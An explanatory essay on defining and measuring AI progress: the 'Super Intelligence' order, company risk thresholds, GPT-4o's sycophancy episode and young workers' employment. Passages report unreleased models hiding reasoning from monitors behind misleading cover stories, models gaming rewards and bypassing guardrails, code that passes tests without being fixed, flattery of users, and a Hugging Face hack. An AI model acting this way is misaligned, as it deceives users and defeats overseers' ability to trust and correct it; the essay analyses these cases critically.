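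The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing federal definition of AI, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter fits that description, so an official could now correctly call one Super Intelligence. This could badly mislead people, because in the AI industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

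The legal definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), but only Congress can write it into a statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has promised that Congress will not use the new term unless it means a model that is close to, or has reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". If a law adopted that meaning, someone would have to specify where the bar is.

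So far the main result is inconsistent naming. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects Giella checked had "AI" in their titles. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. A supplier might then have to show that "SI" in one document means the same as "AI" in another, but its legal duties would not change.

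### Capability thresholds in company safety rules

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The thresholds are based on specific dangerous abilities, so the companies don't have to decide whether a model is AGI. Both companies describe these abilities in advance, test their models for signs of them, and link each one to stronger safeguards, such as blocking certain answers or protecting the model from theft.

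In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

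Anthropic's policy of May 2025 has a similar threshold, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Another threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. These thresholds resemble the tests built from paid work, but the companies use them to decide on precautions rather than to show what a customer could save.

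A responsible company can't wait for an attack to decide that a model has crossed a weapons threshold, so testers need a proxy. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Graders then compared the plans. The trial had the same design as a trial of an office assistant, including a comparison group, but it measured only written plans. A good plan is only weak evidence that its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

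Even when an outcome is safe to measure, it can come too late to serve as a warning, as with AI self-improvement. OpenAI gives two ways to recognize the Critical level. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is an outcome: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), sustained for several months. After three months at that speed, the company would have good proof that it had crossed the threshold, but it would also have gone through about three generations of models, and the later ones would be the main concern.

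Both companies have acted without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. That July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

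### Companies as their own judges

The obvious objection is that the developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether it may sell the product. Words such as "significantly" and "mid-career" give it wide discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, most of the company's automated tests of research ability had become too easy for its models. It relied partly on a survey of its staff to conclude that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. The staff know the job well, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model.

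A company can change its rules as well. In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked the required safeguards. It argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change publicly. Anthropic's argument may be right, but if a company can relax a threshold because competitors ignore it, the threshold restrains the company least when competition is strongest.

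Defenders of company thresholds reply that nobody else has the same access to unreleased models, and that fixed legal tests would soon be out of date. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to solved in well under a year, and a parliament would have had trouble updating a law that quickly. Outside evaluators such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute have also tested models before release, but generally at the developer's invitation.

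Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a threshold. However, the state doesn't set the threshold, so a company could comply by promising little, and $1 million is a small sum for a business with billions in revenue.

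California law lets companies choose which abilities to test for, but it sets the size of the harm they have to consider. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold is much lower, at just over 50 people or $1 billion. A company that planned only for a definition like OpenAI's could overlook an incident that killed 200 people.

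In October 2025, Microsoft negotiated for an independent panel to check OpenAI's judgment of its own technology, because Microsoft stood to lose money if that judgment was wrong. People who could be hurt by a misjudged safety threshold have no contract with the developer, so they would need a legislature to secure a similar check for them.

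## What outcome measures leave out

AI companies test for dangerous abilities before release because waiting for an attack to reveal them would be too late. A developer that reported only outcomes, such as hours saved, revenue or years of healthy life, would often be unable to explain its results or compare them from year to year. It could also overlook people who never bought its product.

### What happened, and why

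Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, prefers to define ideas in AI by processes instead of outcomes. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, for example, defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ngo criticizes this definition. He concedes that defining AI by its outcomes makes it clearer what people are talking about, but he thinks it makes it harder to understand how and why the change might happen. He argues that people predicting AGI know roughly which variables matter, whereas transformative AI could be all sorts of things, and whether a system counts could depend on politics and the economy as much as on the system.

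A company can have the same difficulty with its own figures. Suppose an AI assistant saves a support office 2% of staff time. Staff might be using it in 10% of chats and saving 20% of the time on each, or using it in 40% of chats and saving 5%. A manager who knows only the total can't tell which. If she persuades staff to use the assistant in 80% of chats and the saving per chat stays the same, the total will rise to 16% in the first case but only 4% in the second.

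Even with both numbers, her forecast could be badly wrong. If the assistant is good at refunds and useless at everything else, the extra chats won't go any faster, however often staff open the message box. The manager could check this in an afternoon with a capability test, trying the assistant on old chats of each kind.

The best reply to Ngo is that nobody fully understands how intelligence works, so a definition based on the process may rest on a made-up story. Measuring an outcome is better than relying on such a story. Experts forecast that AI would speed up the developers in METR's study, presumably for plausible reasons, and it took measured completion times to show that they were wrong. People can still study the causes of an outcome after defining it, and the definition may help them decide what to look for.

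Ngo's objection applies to more than revenue and hours. He also classes Legg's definition of intelligence as an outcome definition, since an agent could achieve its goals in any number of ways. Most benchmark scores would then count as outcomes too. GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, doesn't show how the model won the games. To explain such a score, researchers would have to study what happens inside the model. Capability tests are still useful for forecasting, because a developer can cheaply try a system on many kinds of task before anyone depends on it.

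### Models without customers

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for the news site Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products for science or office work instead.

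Her sources are anonymous, but Anthropic itself described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report published in August. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it but was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Because Model 2 had no customers, outcome measures such as subscription revenue or time saved for clients would not have covered it.

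Unreleased models have still affected the outside world. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also links unreleased models to some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Even a released model could have abilities that no customer would knowingly pay for. According to Mills's sources, for example, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them, or written a misleading "cover story" in its place. A customer deceived by a model might even report being satisfied with it.

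Defenders of outcome measures can reply that use inside a company has outcomes too. Anthropic could measure how much faster its engineers work with Model 2, and anyone can count hacks once they become public. This reply narrows the problem to measures that rely on *customers'* outcomes. But outsiders see a company's internal results only if it publishes them, and hack counts reveal a model's ability to hack only after it has caused harm.

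In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers' savings could not have been a reason for that decision, because the model was not yet on general sale.

Capability tests work only while they are hard enough to detect improvements between models. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier risk assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A company in that position has a powerful model but neither customers' results nor informative test scores to judge it by.

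### Goodhart's law and a flattering chatbot

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. He observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The same can happen to any measure that people turn into a target. If users are happy with a chatbot, for example, it is usually helpful. But a developer who starts rewarding happiness directly can increase it by making the chatbot either more helpful or more pleasing. If pleasing people is easier, happiness will become a less reliable sign of helpfulness.

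In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a prompt, scores its replies, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If flattery scores well, the model will flatter more, even if no one cheats and the developer didn't want flattery.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

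An invented example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.5 on clicks, because many people dislike bad news. A flattering reply scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 on clicks. If w is the weight on clicks, the total is:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × clicks

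| Weight on clicks | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours flattery once thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks have more than half the weight. At a low weight the same clicks might be useful, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model generally did well on the company's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

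The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who is told that their restaurant idea is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and regret the investment a year later. Asking users months afterwards whether the advice had helped would measure the outcome much better. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so it could hardly have waited months before each one.

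The episode is weaker evidence against outcome measures than it first appears. OpenAI's test sets also missed the problem, which became obvious only when the public used the model. The clicks were also a poor proxy for whether users benefited. OpenAI's remedies were to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and be willing to block a release over bad behaviour even when trials with users look good. A test for sycophancy measures how a model tends to behave, which can be hard to see from users' approval.

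### People outside the buyer's account

A company that buys an AI assistant can compare what it pays with what it saves, but neither figure includes the effect on people it would otherwise have hired. Alibaba's trial, for example, covered existing customer service agents, so it could not show whether the company would later hire fewer new ones.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such effects in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could automate their tasks.

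Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would also have grown by 10%:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses the same payroll data to show the contrast between age groups in customer service, where employment of older workers held steady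 or grew.

None of this proves that AI was responsible. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined an earlier version of the study, consider the diagnosis flawed and argue that hiring in exposed jobs began to slow months before ChatGPT was released.

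The slowdown's early start is a good reason to doubt that AI began it. The early start does less to explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates, a rival explanation, had peaked. Something else could have started the slowdown, and AI could have prolonged it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

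French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But contracts are also ending less often, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

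Those findings are consistent with each other. If a firm normally hires 100 people a year and loses 100, and both numbers fall to 80, its headcount stays the same. Twenty people who would have been hired are not, and neither the firm's payroll total nor its AI budget would show this.

The Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI, though not entirely. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49 (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's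 *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that workers in highly exposed occupations were about as likely to lose or leave a job as other workers, but that unemployed people in those occupations have had more difficulty finding work.

The fall in hiring of young people is better established than its cause. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

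Supporters of outcome measures can fairly reply that hiring and employment are outcomes too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted them for millions of people without asking whether any AI system was intelligent. A developer that reports only its customers' savings misses these effects because it chose to count only its customers' outcomes. It could include other people's outcomes, but it would need data that no single customer has.

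Researchers needed some information about capability to find the gap. Employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% across all occupations and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The fall among young workers stood out only after Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations by what language models could do.

### Comparing one year with the next

A developer's revenue can fall while its product improves, and rise while the product stays the same. Suppose a company sells an assistant that saves each customer $1,500 worth of work a year. In the second year the assistant stays the same, but a competitor forces the company to cut its price, and more customers sign up.

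| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | 70% | 70% |
| Price per customer | $1,000 | $400 |
| Customers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Developer's revenue | $10 million | $8 million |
| Customers' total saving after paying for the assistant | $5 million | $22 million |

The developer's revenue fell by 20% and its customers' savings more than quadrupled, but neither resulted from a change in the model's quality. An investor might call the second year a failure even though a customer might consider it a breakthrough.

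Firms also need time to learn how to use a product. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France between February and April. Roughly two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, and 31% of those users reported productivity gains so far. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate reduction in jobs and no significant fall in their own prices. If 45% of users reported gains next year, the percentage alone would not show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from another year's practice.

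Changes in method can also mislead readers. In less than a year, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reported a decline for young workers of 13%, then 16%, and now 19%. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, while the latest comes from a simpler comparison of exposed and less exposed workers. On that simpler comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points, although the first and latest headline figures differ by six.

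Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the change openly and will now update the main results every month. A developer could do something similar by keeping its method fixed and reporting prices, the number of users and savings per user separately. That would make it much easier to see what had changed.

Capability tests can't measure progress indefinitely either, because a model can reach the maximum score, as GPT-6.2 did on ARC-AGI-3. Revenue has no maximum, which is one advantage it has over almost every benchmark.

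### What outcomes can do that scores can't

Two-thirds of French firms use generative AI, and 31% of those firms report productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms. That share can't be calculated from benchmark scores. The Oxford-led study of medical chatbots found a similar gap between the models' medical knowledge and what their users got right. Finding out whether a product benefits anyone eventually requires studying the people who use it.

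Harms are also outcomes, and people can count them with the same methods they use for benefits. A hospital that reports hours saved could also report missed diagnoses from the same trial, and a software company could publish security incidents next to pull requests. Developers who publish only benefits may do so because those figures are flattering.

Capability scores can also reward the wrong behavior. Mills explains that models trained by reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score. A coding model might learn to make its tests pass without fixing the software. Its score would rise, but a customer who used the software for invoices would see that they were still wrong.

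A live trial can't fully solve this problem, as the thumbs-up clicks showed. But a flaw that inflates a model's score on a particular test is unlikely to inflate a firm's bank balance too. Using both kinds of evidence therefore makes a single flaw easier to notice.

### Dropping the word or dropping the tests

Two hypothetical developers, Northway and Southgate, both measure their customers' savings. Northway never mentions AGI, but it also tests what its models can do and how they behave, including models it doesn't sell, and publishes those results alongside the savings. Southgate's chief executive promises AGI in every speech, but the company's only other measure is revenue.

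| Gap in the evidence | Northway | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining and forecasting results | Smaller, because tests show which tasks the model can handle | Remains |
| Models without customers | Much smaller while the tests are hard enough | Remains |
| Rewarding the wrong thing | Smaller if it tests for the right behaviour | Remains |
| People outside the buyer's account | Remains | Remains |
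| Comparing one year with the next | Smaller until models reach the maximum score | Remains |

The gaps are the same whether a company often uses the term "AGI", as Southgate does, or never mentions it, like Northway. The difference between the companies comes from testing. Testing matters most for unreleased models, because they have no customer results to use instead. It helps less when the rewards are wrong, as in April 2025, when OpenAI had plenty of tests but lacked the one it needed. Testing also does not show Northway what happens to young job applicants. To learn that, both companies would have to count outcomes for people who are not their customers.

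Using the term "AGI" can encourage people to test capability, but neither requires the other. A company that promises AGI invites people to ask how it will know when it has succeeded, while a company that promises to save time on invoices does not. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues developed detailed tests because they wanted to make AGI measurable. However, Nadella talks about AGI without proposing any test of capability, and OpenAI's test for dangerous cyber abilities did not depend on the term.

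Toner thinks people who also use "AGI" to talk about the future mostly want to say either that some development will change everything or that AI still has a long way to go. The specific milestones she recommends would serve the first purpose. For example, AI as adaptable as a human could cause massive and permanent job losses. For the second, people can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". She also likes vivid examples, including a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. That example describes an outcome, and she finds energy use more informative than the usual economic figures.

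The word still conveys breadth, which Northway's list of scores might not. Several specialized models might have earned the scores between them, and a hospital that wanted one assistant for patients' records, staff rotas and insurance disputes would need to know if they had. Northway could address this by stating which model earned each score and testing whether that model can learn a job that isn't on the list.
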